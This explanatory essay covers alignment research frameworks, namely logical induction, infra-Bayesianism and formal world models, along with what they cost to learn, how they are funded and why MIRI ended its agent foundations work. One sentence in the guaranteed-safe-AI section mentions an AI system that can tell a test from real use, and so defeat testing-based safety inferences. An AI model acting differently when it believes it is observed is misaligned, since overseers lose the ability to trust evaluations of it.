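# Custom mathematical frameworks in AI alignment: what they cost to learn and whether that cost makes them hard to abandon

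## What are these frameworks, and in what sense is the work put into them an investment?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most alignment researchers study existing language models with standard machine learning tools. A much smaller number believe those tools lack the necessary concepts and have developed new mathematics to supply them. The main examples are logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted; infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their whole environment; and a group of languages for modelling the world that the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying mathematicians to develop. All of them take considerable effort to learn, and few people outside these research programmes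 use them. Researchers who have made that effort, and funders who have paid for it, may therefore be more reluctant to drop a framework than its prospects justify.

### Agent foundations and realizability

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism belong to agent foundations, the search for mathematical theories of reasoning and decision-making for agents that are part of the world they reason about. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events, dates the start of agent foundations to 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, turned from public outreach to formal mathematics. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the plan is to work out what it means for any agent to be aligned, whatever it is made of, find the conditions that every aligned system must meet, and eventually use them to design systems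 that stay safe when they reflect on and change themselves.

The standard theory of learning under uncertainty is Bayesian. An agent begins with a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability (together these form the prior), and updates them as evidence comes in. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is on the list. When it holds, and the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions will approach the truth as long as it keeps to the same policy.

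Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses coin flips to show what happens without that assumption. Her learner believes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, and it initially treats all biases as equally likely. After *n* flips with *h* heads, it assigns heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next flip, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the learner's beliefs are false, but it settles near one half, which is the best of the hypotheses it considers and a tolerable answer.

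Gelb's other sequence is worse for the learner: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After the eight tails, the learner has seen ten tails in fifteen flips, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 65%. The next sixteen flips are all heads. The learner wrongly favors tails for the first five, then comes to favor heads, and keeps favoring heads for the first eleven flips of the following run of tails. These stretches of wrong predictions keep getting longer, so more data does not help.

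Gelb could fix this learner by adding the doubling sequence to its list. That fix isn't available to an agent inside its own world, because the agent cannot write down a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, and the world contains the agent along with everything else. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. It also prevents an agent from modelling itself perfectly before it rewrites its own code, and two agents from modelling each other perfectly. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda led to infra-Bayesianism, complains in an interview that Gelb quotes: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

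A commenter under Gelb's essay doubted that irreflexivity is always a problem for a learner. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions is being applied to graphs. One returns the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute either in general. Yet the learner can tell them apart by submitting one graph in which every point joins every other, because the first function returns the number of points and the second returns one. So a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never run. A reply in the thread said that such cases are contrived, and that no one should expect to find a class of hypotheses that people can specify in practice, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe.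 The reply is surely right about the universe. But the strictly alternating coin shows that a false prior sometimes does little harm. How much new mathematics the problem deserves therefore depends on how often an AI system's situation resembles the doubling runs instead, which the argument from irreflexivity does not establish.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the formal world model

Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal to release AI outputs only with a checkable proof that they meet a safety specification relative to a formal model of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their definition is somewhat looser than "proof" suggests, since it also accepts a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that converges as computing power grows.

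Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, for example if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. The inference would fail altogether for an AI system that can tell a test from real use. They conclude that strong guarantees need a model of the system's surroundings. For example, a proof that a system will never act in a way that leads to a person being harmed has to refer to a mathematical description of the world, because whether an action leads to harm depends on what happens in the world afterwards.

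This description is meant to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too many possibilities. It should also handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. A proof about the model does not protect anyone if the real world does something the model rules out. Engineers who want a certificate therefore face something close to the realizability problem, which explains why some of the same mathematical ideas appear in both programmes. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is funding languages in which people could write such models.

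### Custom and borrowed mathematics

A custom framework is a body of definitions, notation and theorems built mainly by and for one research programme. Infra-Bayesianism is the clearest case. Kosoy and a few collaborators created it for her agenda, and hardly anyone outside that agenda uses its vocabulary.

Developmental interpretability, by contrast, takes many of its concepts from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for reasons unrelated to alignment. Its researchers, many of them at an organisation called Timaeus, study how structures form inside a neural network during training. The theory is difficult, and a newcomer may need as long to learn it as to learn a custom framework. But textbooks already exist, and statisticians with no stake in AI safety still work on the subject, so other people would value what Timaeus's staff know even if the organisation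 closed.

The difference is one of degree, since every framework builds on existing mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism starts from credal sets, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, each set representing one uncertain belief. Theorists of imprecise probability were using credal sets long before Kosoy, so the custom part is only what she and her collaborators added to them.

### What the work costs

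A sunk cost is time or money already spent that no later choice can recover. A switching cost is the retraining and lost output a researcher would face in moving to other work. Unlike a sunk cost, it is a valid reason to stay. The time spent learning a framework also builds skill, some of which is framework-specific, meaning it is useful inside that framework and worth little outside it. "Investment" is a fair word here because skill makes a researcher's next hour in the framework more productive than a beginner's.

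The most obvious investment is the time spent learning. Gelb's essay opens a series with three further expositions, each with a separate post for the proofs. One exposition teaches reinforcement learning, the theory of agents that learn from reward; another teaches credal sets; the last applies a variant called fuzzy infra-Bayesianism to puzzles in which someone predicts the agent's choice before the agent makes it. A reader who finishes the series and then leaves the subject can't get those hours back. She keeps what she learned about reinforcement learning and the convex analysis behind credal sets, which economists, statisticians and engineers all use, but the framework's own notation is no longer useful to her. To switch fields, she has to learn whatever the next one requires that she doesn't already know, and the more hours she put into the general mathematics, the less she has left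 to learn.

The time spent on a proof can't be recovered, but the theorem stays in print even if its author leaves the framework. The author does lose speed, because someone who has proved ten results in a framework will find the eleventh more quickly than an outsider would, and will be slow again for a while in a new subject. How much of the work keeps its value also depends on how the author presents it. The recent outputs that Arb Research lists for Kosoy's agenda include *Ambiguous Online Learning* and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, whose titles use the language of ordinary learning theory (regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy available). The list also includes *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which few people will open unless they already know the framework.

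When definitions change, someone must rewrite the textbooks and lecture notes. The old text is a sunk cost, and little of it is useful elsewhere, though the skill of explaining hard mathematics is. The future rewriting falls on those who stay, so it is a reason to leave, and it is easy to overlook when counting only the work already done. In *Infrabayesianism*, a March 2022 notice on a discussion server for category theorists, Rogers (2022) passed on an advertisement for someone to produce teaching material such as a textbook and exercises. Gelb's new introduction appeared three years later. MIRI had commissioned it, and she continued it at CORAL, the research group around Kosoy's agenda. Neither Rogers nor Gelb gives changed definitions as the reason, and a young subject may just need several introductions.

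Rogers explained the advertisement by noting that AI safety had some very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a few people could then follow. That makes hiring expensive. A group leader who spends months training a recruit cannot recover that time, and must spend as much again on the next recruit if the group continues in the same direction. If the group changes direction, retraining or replacing staff is a switching cost. Funders pay for skill that belongs to someone else, so a grant that taught a student convex analysis may still benefit another programme, even one the funder dislikes.

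### Why staying proves little

Suppose a researcher has worked on a framework for six years without an application and begins a seventh. She may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to continue because of the work already put in when the expected future results favour stopping. Or she may stand to lose more than she would gain by moving to other work. Or she may think the framework has a 5% chance of mattering enormously, and six years without an application are hardly evidence against that. Selection makes it harder for an observer to tell whether people are reasoning well. People who lose faith tend to leave, so after six years the ones who remain are those who rated the framework highest at the outset, and they will look stubborn even if everybody in the original group reasoned well. Leaving isn't better evidence of good reasoning, since a person may have left years too late.

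It would be stronger evidence that a framework is hard to abandon if a researcher or funder named a test in advance, said that failure would be a reason to stop, saw the test fail, and continued anyway. Even that would be open to dispute, because a missed deadline for a theorem may only mean that the problem was harder than expected, and someone may reasonably conclude from a failed test that the test was badly chosen. Much depends on the explanation they give afterwards, which deserves suspicion if it was available before the test and nobody mentioned it.

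Cleaner evidence of a sunk-cost effect would be choices that vary with past investment among people with equal prospects. This is hard to find because investment usually changes prospects, since someone who has spent six years on a framework really is better at it than someone who has spent six weeks. A test would need some people to invest more without gaining more. For example, a summer course on infra-Bayesianism could use a lottery to decide who pays the fee and who attends free, so that everyone leaves with the same training and opportunities. If those who paid stuck with the subject longer, the sunk fee would be the likely explanation. Such comparisons need a fair number of people, and too few work on the custom frameworks.

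### How many people, and how much money

Arb Research estimates staff in full-time equivalents, and the *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts staff by organisation. The table combines the two for the research lines discussed here.

| Research line | Staff, Arb Research | Staff by organisation, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* | Funders, Arb Research |
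|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (infra-Bayesianism) | 3 | CORAL 2 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Other agent foundations | no overall figure | Dovetail 5, Orthogonal 1, MIRI 10 until 2024 | none listed |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 | ARIA 1 | ARIA, Manifund, Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mila/CIFAR |
| Developmental interpretability (borrowed mathematics) | 10–50 | Timaeus 8 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |

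These numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and its *Methodology* page warns that the same people can appear under several agendas, so the estimates do not add up to a total. The forum count covers only organisations that its author recognised as working on AI safety, and one academic commented that it therefore misses many people, especially in universities. The two figures for guaranteed safe AI probably differ because the forum count includes ARIA's own staff but not the researchers it pays elsewhere. Still, CORAL, Dovetail and Orthogonal together have eight people, a little over 1% of the 620 in technical AI safety.

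Money is harder to divide, and Arb Research does not collate it. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $764 million in grants up to June 2026, of which $74 million came from ARIA. It also says that agent foundations stopped convincing donors around 2020 and 2021, when large neural networks took over the field. Its event log for agent foundations has only one entry after that period, MIRI's change of mission in 2024. The log is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of entries depends on how thoroughly its compiler searched, and papers on agent foundations have continued to appear.

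The big funders have grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, at $409 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million and $64 million for the same years. Three salaries at an infra-Bayesian group are a tiny share of these budgets, so a grantmaker has little money sunk in the framework and could easily stop funding it. The researchers have invested much more, in years of their own work. ARIA, by contrast, has already committed tens of millions of dollars of public money.

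## How does logical induction work, and what does it take to learn?

Nearly all of logical induction is in one long paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. This makes it easier to see what a newcomer has to learn than it is with the other frameworks. Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* traces the idea back to a post he wrote in June 2013 about combining different probabilities for the same event. By that account, the framework took about three years to build.

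### Probabilities for mathematical statements

The axioms of arithmetic determine every decimal digit of π, and the ordinary rules of probability give probability 1 to whatever follows from one's assumptions and 0 to whatever contradicts them. But nobody can compute the 10^1,000,000th digit, and a sensible person asked whether it is a 7 would put the chance at one in ten. *Logical Induction*, an announcement for a University of Cambridge talk, makes the same point about unproved conjectures. Mathematicians have evidence for many of them from related theorems, but standard probability theory does not account for evidence about something the axioms already decide.

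The usual defence of those rules is a betting argument. Someone whose probabilities break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so a bettor who wants to be safe from every bookmaker must know all of logic. Eells and, before him, Ian Hacking wanted a weaker standard. Garrabrant's group supplied one that requires safety only from bookmakers who can work out their bets reasonably quickly.

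### Prices, proofs and traders

Each day the reasoner puts a price between $0 and $1 on every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence of daily prices a market and require that a program can compute it.

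A separate program, called the deductive process, publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the list for day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day *n* if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything on that day's list true. Some plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, and they stay plausible until the published sentences rule them out.

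A trader is a program that issues an order each day. It might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sell one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, at a net cost of $2.47. The program must be efficiently computable, meaning its running time on day *n* stays below some polynomial in *n*. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

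Trades must vary continuously with price because some sentences refer to the market itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. At any price below 50 cents, a share is worth $1 and a trader profits by buying. At 50 cents or more, it is worth nothing and a trader profits by selling. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. A continuous trader must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the price can settle there.

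A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash, which may be negative, plus the value in that world of the shares it holds. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

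A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem, but neither A nor B can be proved on its own. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", the package is worth at least $10 in every plausible world. The trader would make at least $5 on every package for as long as the market kept those prices.

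### A worked example

Suppose a program quickly writes out one theorem a day, each with a proof so long that the *n*th proof appears only on day 2ⁿ. Suppose also that on day *n* the market always prices the *n*th theorem at 60 cents.

A reckless trader buys one share in a different sentence every day. By day 1,000 it has spent $600, and the deductive process has proved only nine of the sentences. In the worst plausible world the other 991 are false, so the trader's shares are worth $9 and its net worth is −$591. The possible loss keeps growing, so this trader does not exploit the market, even though every sentence it bought is a theorem.

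A patient trader buys one share for 60 cents on day 1 and waits for the proof. When the proof appears on day 2, the share is worth $1 in every plausible world, a gain of 40 cents. The trader then buys a share of that day's theorem. After *k* proofs, with one more share outstanding, its net worth is at least 0.40*k* − 0.60 dollars. It never risks more than 60 cents and its gains are unbounded, so it exploits the market.

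A logical inductor therefore cannot price such theorems at 60 cents for ever. The same argument rules out any price that keeps falling short of $1 by a fixed margin. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* has to approach $1, although its proof will not appear until day 2ⁿ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. For their proof to work, the patient trader must detect when a theorem's proof has arrived without exceeding the trader's time limit. They give it a routine that checks for a limited number of steps and, if it has not finished, treats the sentence as still unproved.

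### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market that meets the logical induction criterion for any deductive process.

The first step is to combine all the traders into one, called the trading firm. There are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, but a program can list them by going through every pair of a computer program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as the polynomial allows and counts it as making no trade if it hasn't answered by then. On day *n* the firm uses the first *n* traders on the list. It runs copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget in a plausible world. The copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gets a weight of 2^−(*k*+*b*).

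These weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains inside the firm, so the firm would exploit the market too. So it is enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit.

A second routine, the market maker, receives the firm's order for the day as a function of prices that nobody has set yet. Any set of prices can be adjusted by raising the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number the firm would sell, stopping at $0 or $1. This adjustment is continuous because the orders are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so its trades can't make a profit in any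 world.

The fixed point is easy to see when the market has only one sentence. If the firm buys 0.8 − *p* shares at price *p* (and sells when this is negative), the adjusted price is *p* + 0.8 − *p*, or 80 cents, where the firm does not trade. If the firm buys one share at every price, the adjustment pushes the price to $1.

The exact fixed point may involve numbers that a computer can't write down, so the market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in any world. Over all days these gains add up to less than $1. So the firm does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficiently computable trader.

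### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that one might want in a reasoner about logic and show that their algorithm has twelve. They designed it to meet only two of these, that it is computable and that no fast trader can exploit it. They prove the other ten as theorems, mostly by supposing that the property fails and describing a trader that would profit from the failure.

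The proof that prices converge is typical. If the price of a sentence kept swinging below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. To make this rigorous, the trader has to phase in its orders to keep them continuous, and must never hold more than one share. Otherwise it might buy 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, profiting on every batch but risking more each time. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and contradictions at $0.

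The achievement of logical induction is how early it prices sentences correctly. Pricing all theorems correctly in the limit is easy, since a program can price everything at zero and move each sentence to $1 when its proof appears. Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that no general proof of this exists. Each separate case can be proved by running the program on that input. A logical inductor comes to price the claim for input *n* near $1 by day *n*, however long the program would take to run. Its prices for the three possible outputs will add up to about $1, even though it may be unable to predict which one will occur.

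When there is no pattern to find, prices settle on the right frequency. If no fast method can predict certain far-off digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents. Logical inductors are also calibrated, in that the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents tends to 80% if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues give a sequence where the proportion doesn't converge. They group sentences into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true if one very distant digit of π is even and all false otherwise. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but the running proportion of true sentences never settles. If a fast program can find each answer before the next forecast is due, the convergence condition is unnecessary and the average error goes to zero.

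The theorems about self-trust matter most to agent foundations. Gödel and others showed that formal proof systems can't fully prove their own reliability. A logical inductor does better, in that its price for a sentence today matches the price it expects on a given later day, with a vanishing error. Its price today, conditional on the later price being above 95 cents, is also at least about 95 cents, even if the sentence currently looks unlikely. The exact theorem uses a gradual threshold, because a sharp one would cause trouble with sentences about the later price itself. The market can also handle sentences of the form "my price today is below 80 cents", whose prices tend to 80 cents.

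### Limits

All these guarantees describe behavior in the limit. Changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so one could set every price to zero for the first trillion days and the criterion would still hold. Garrabrant and colleagues use "timely" to mean learning a pattern by day *n*, but the term doesn't guarantee when such learning starts.

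The patient trader shows how weak the pressure on prices can be. It buys on day 1 and collects on day 2, then buys and collects again, with gains on days 4, 16 and 65,536, for a total of $1.60. Its next gain comes on day 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they chose such traders to make the proofs easy and that cleverer ones would profit sooner. Still, the criterion sets no deadline for any trader's profits.

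Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable formula can give, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. With such a formula, a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against the formula's deadlines. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is strictly below $1, so for some margin the price misses its deadline. Since no program can decide which sentences are theorems, the formula cannot exist. This result covers all sentences at once and does not exclude useful rates for narrower classes. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence for later work.

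The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. For every list of prices it tries, the market maker checks the firm's profit under every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, and fifty sentences have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and state that logical inductors are not intended for practical use. They compare logical induction to Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that weighs every program that might have generated the data, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, but its central idea of consulting many experts and rewarding accurate ones is common in machine learning. It is reasonable to hope that logical induction will supply a similar idea for reasoning about logic, but that depends on future work by other people.

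The framework does not cover action. A logical inductor has prices but no goals, and it does not choose which question to think about next. Its guarantees concern infinite sequences of facts, so they do not help a decision-maker who needs to know one particular fact by Friday. The algorithm lacks the two properties a working agent would need most, efficiency and the ability to concentrate on the claims that bear on a decision. It also lacks a third, becoming certain of a general law as it sees all the instances, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can combine this property with some of the other desirable ones.

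### What a reader has to learn

The paper runs to more than 120 pages with its appendices, but a reader who wants only the main results can stop much earlier. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote the main-text proofs of convergence, calibration to unpredictable sequences and provability induction so that a reader needs only the notation, the basic framework and one extra definition. The appendices give shorter proofs of the same theorems, but these depend on much more machinery. Skill with that machinery is almost entirely framework-specific. It is worth learning for someone who means to prove many theorems about logical inductors, and hardly anyone else has a reason to learn it.

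| What a reader needs | Where it comes in | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional and first-order logic, Peano arithmetic | Sentences, plausible worlds, the deductive process | Mathematical logic, formal verification |
| Turing machines, the halting problem, polynomial time | Fast traders, the absence of a computable rate | Theoretical computer science |
| Gödel's method of writing sentences that refer to themselves | Sentences about their own price | Logic, other work in agent foundations |
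| Brouwer's fixed-point theorem | The market maker | Game theory, economics |
| Measuring a sentence's complexity by the shortest program that prints it | The comparison with Solomonoff induction | Information theory, theories of ideal prediction |
| The paper's own vocabulary for trading strategies, weighted subsequences and delayed feedback | The stronger theorems and the appendices | Very little |

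Graduates in mathematics or computer science will have met several of these subjects, but few will have studied all of them. Only the last row is custom, and some of the ideas behind it are older than the paper. Statisticians had already used fixed points to choose forecasts that a continuous betting strategy cannot beat, a method called defensive forecasting. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge earlier work by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that used prediction markets as a learning method. So a person who learns to prove theorems by inventing a profitable trader can use the technique elsewhere in the theory of forecasting.

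There are several shorter ways to learn logical induction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the main properties and leaves the proofs to a longer paper, so it suits readers who want to use the results but not extend them. There is also an online summary for people without much mathematical training, and a guide for software engineers that implements the whole algorithm in Python. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, which was never finished, is a companion to the original paper that fills in the mathematical background it assumes. The page's existence suggests that this background was an obstacle for interested readers.

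The differences between these routes show what kind of effort the framework requires, though they don't measure how long it takes to learn. Reading the summary takes an evening and teaches the idea of prices and traders. Checking a theorem means working through the definitions in the main text, which takes perhaps weeks for someone who already knows logic. Proving something new also requires the appendices. A researcher who got that far and then moved on would lose the use of the last row of the table and keep the rest, so they would lose only a modest amount by switching. MIRI has since closed its agent foundations team. The paper builds on Demski's earlier work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences, but he now prefers infra-Bayesianism.

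### What researchers have built on it

The closest link between logical induction and infra-Bayesianism is Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017). A standard Bayesian hypothesis has to describe everything the learner will observe, but Kosoy allows hypotheses that describe only part of it. Each of these incomplete models is a convex set containing every probability distribution that agrees with the partial description. She proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, in a suitable measure of distance, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. The method resembles the market in logical induction, with gamblers in place of traders and forecasts set so that no gambler can win without limit from a limited stake.

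Neither Kosoy's gamblers nor the traders of logical induction need to understand the whole world. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as one reason their framework succeeds. A trader who notices that the prices of "A" and "not A" add up to 70 cents can buy both and profit without knowing what A means, and such trades make the market more consistent. This approach partly answers the realizability problem, since a learner can benefit from a true regularity even if the true environment isn't among those it considers. Kosoy's later theory replaces her convex sets with more general objects called infradistributions.

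Logical induction has no account of action, and *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, offers one. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and receives advice from hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Roughly, the agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises. This implies, for example, that the agent learns to value a bet on unpredictable digits of π at its average payoff. The theory clearly draws on logical induction, with promises in place of prices. Its main weakness is that its guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only in the long run.

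Recent work also presents the framework as a tool others might use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that plays a game against another program and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. A limited proof search can only succeed or fail. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the sentence "my opponent cooperates" and revise it as the search continues. The agent would still need a rule for turning that probability into a move, which the logical induction criterion does not provide.

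*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, August 2026) takes another approach to incomplete models. Its example is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A good predictor should get the even bits right. Earlier researchers had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to do this, though a corrected version succeeds. Kusum uses a predictor with access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it.

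Her argument compares this predictor with a rival that follows the partial rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor everywhere else. The rival is in the predictor's class of hypotheses, so it can outscore the predictor only by a bounded total, which depends on the length of the rule's description. More generally, when a model gives only upper and lower bounds on the probability of the next bit, the predictions approach the permitted range with probability 1. She also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence.

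These are closely related to the guarantees in logical induction, and Kusum cites both the 2016 paper and Kosoy's. But her proofs use no traders or market, and instead require the theory behind Solomonoff induction. They also rely on a reflective oracle, which no program can supply, so her approach loses the computability of a logical inductor, which a program can compute, however slowly.

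## Why did MIRI stop funding agent foundations, and what did its researchers do next?

MIRI stopped funding agent foundations at the end of June 2024 because its leaders had come to doubt that the work would produce significant results before AI systems overtake people. They had given up on a separate, mostly secret research programme in 2020 for a similar reason. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who all worked on agent foundations at MIRI, have since published on closely related problems, though they have seldom used the same formalism for long.

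### What Open Philanthropy thought of the work

Open Philanthropy's staff examined agent foundations before MIRI's leaders had voiced any doubts about it. In 2016 they asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months and received five, four of them about assigning probabilities to logical statements. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer.

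Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Before it knew the result, MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. This weakens the review as evidence against MIRI.

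Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. It warned that in two or three years it was unlikely to keep renewing its support unless it saw a stronger case for the research. Part of the grant was for other things, such as MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher regarded as outstanding in the field. Logical induction was the only one of the five results that outside academics had not reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. The foundation was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, since it had by then made several other grants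 in AI safety.

The foundation had said what would change its mind, and it renewed its funding after receiving new evidence of that kind. The evidence was thin and came largely from one reviewer, and the views of the foundation's advisers still left it sceptical on balance. It was funding a small chance that very unusual research would turn out to be extremely valuable, which a funder can reasonably do even when it doesn't expect the mathematics to work.

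### The 2017 programme

In 2017 MIRI opened another line of research alongside agent foundations. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, traced it to his own ideas and those of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, so that people could understand and align the resulting systems from the start. Staff tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell. MIRI could therefore use good engineers, while agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI kept most of the results secret.

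Soares called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and warned that people who weren't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't like it either. He said MIRI was still studying the older problems in parallel, as a major focus. He also wrote that none of the staff expected the new programme to die soon.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was slow progress. He thought a project too slow to finish before someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) should give way to one that might. A lack of money did not force the decision, since Open Philanthropy had given MIRI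 $4.38 million in 2020 and other donors had given about $2 million. Some staff left MIRI, others tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments.

This verdict did not cover agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, both on agent foundations, as its most interesting public work of the year. Outsiders also cannot learn much about the secret programme's mathematics from its failure, because MIRI published so little of it.

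### The decision in 2024

MIRI spent much of 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while keeping the agent foundations team at the same size. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median forecast for the time until AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6 years.

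Even so, Bourgon said that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. In the April newsletter, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications staff, wrote that MIRI was still supporting various technical programmes. MIRI was also starting a team on the technical side of AI regulation, which it hoped would have five to eight people by the end of the year.

In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced they had grown more pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, which would have meant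 MIRI receiving and administering the group's money. They concluded that parting ways made the most sense, but did not explain why they rejected the alternatives.

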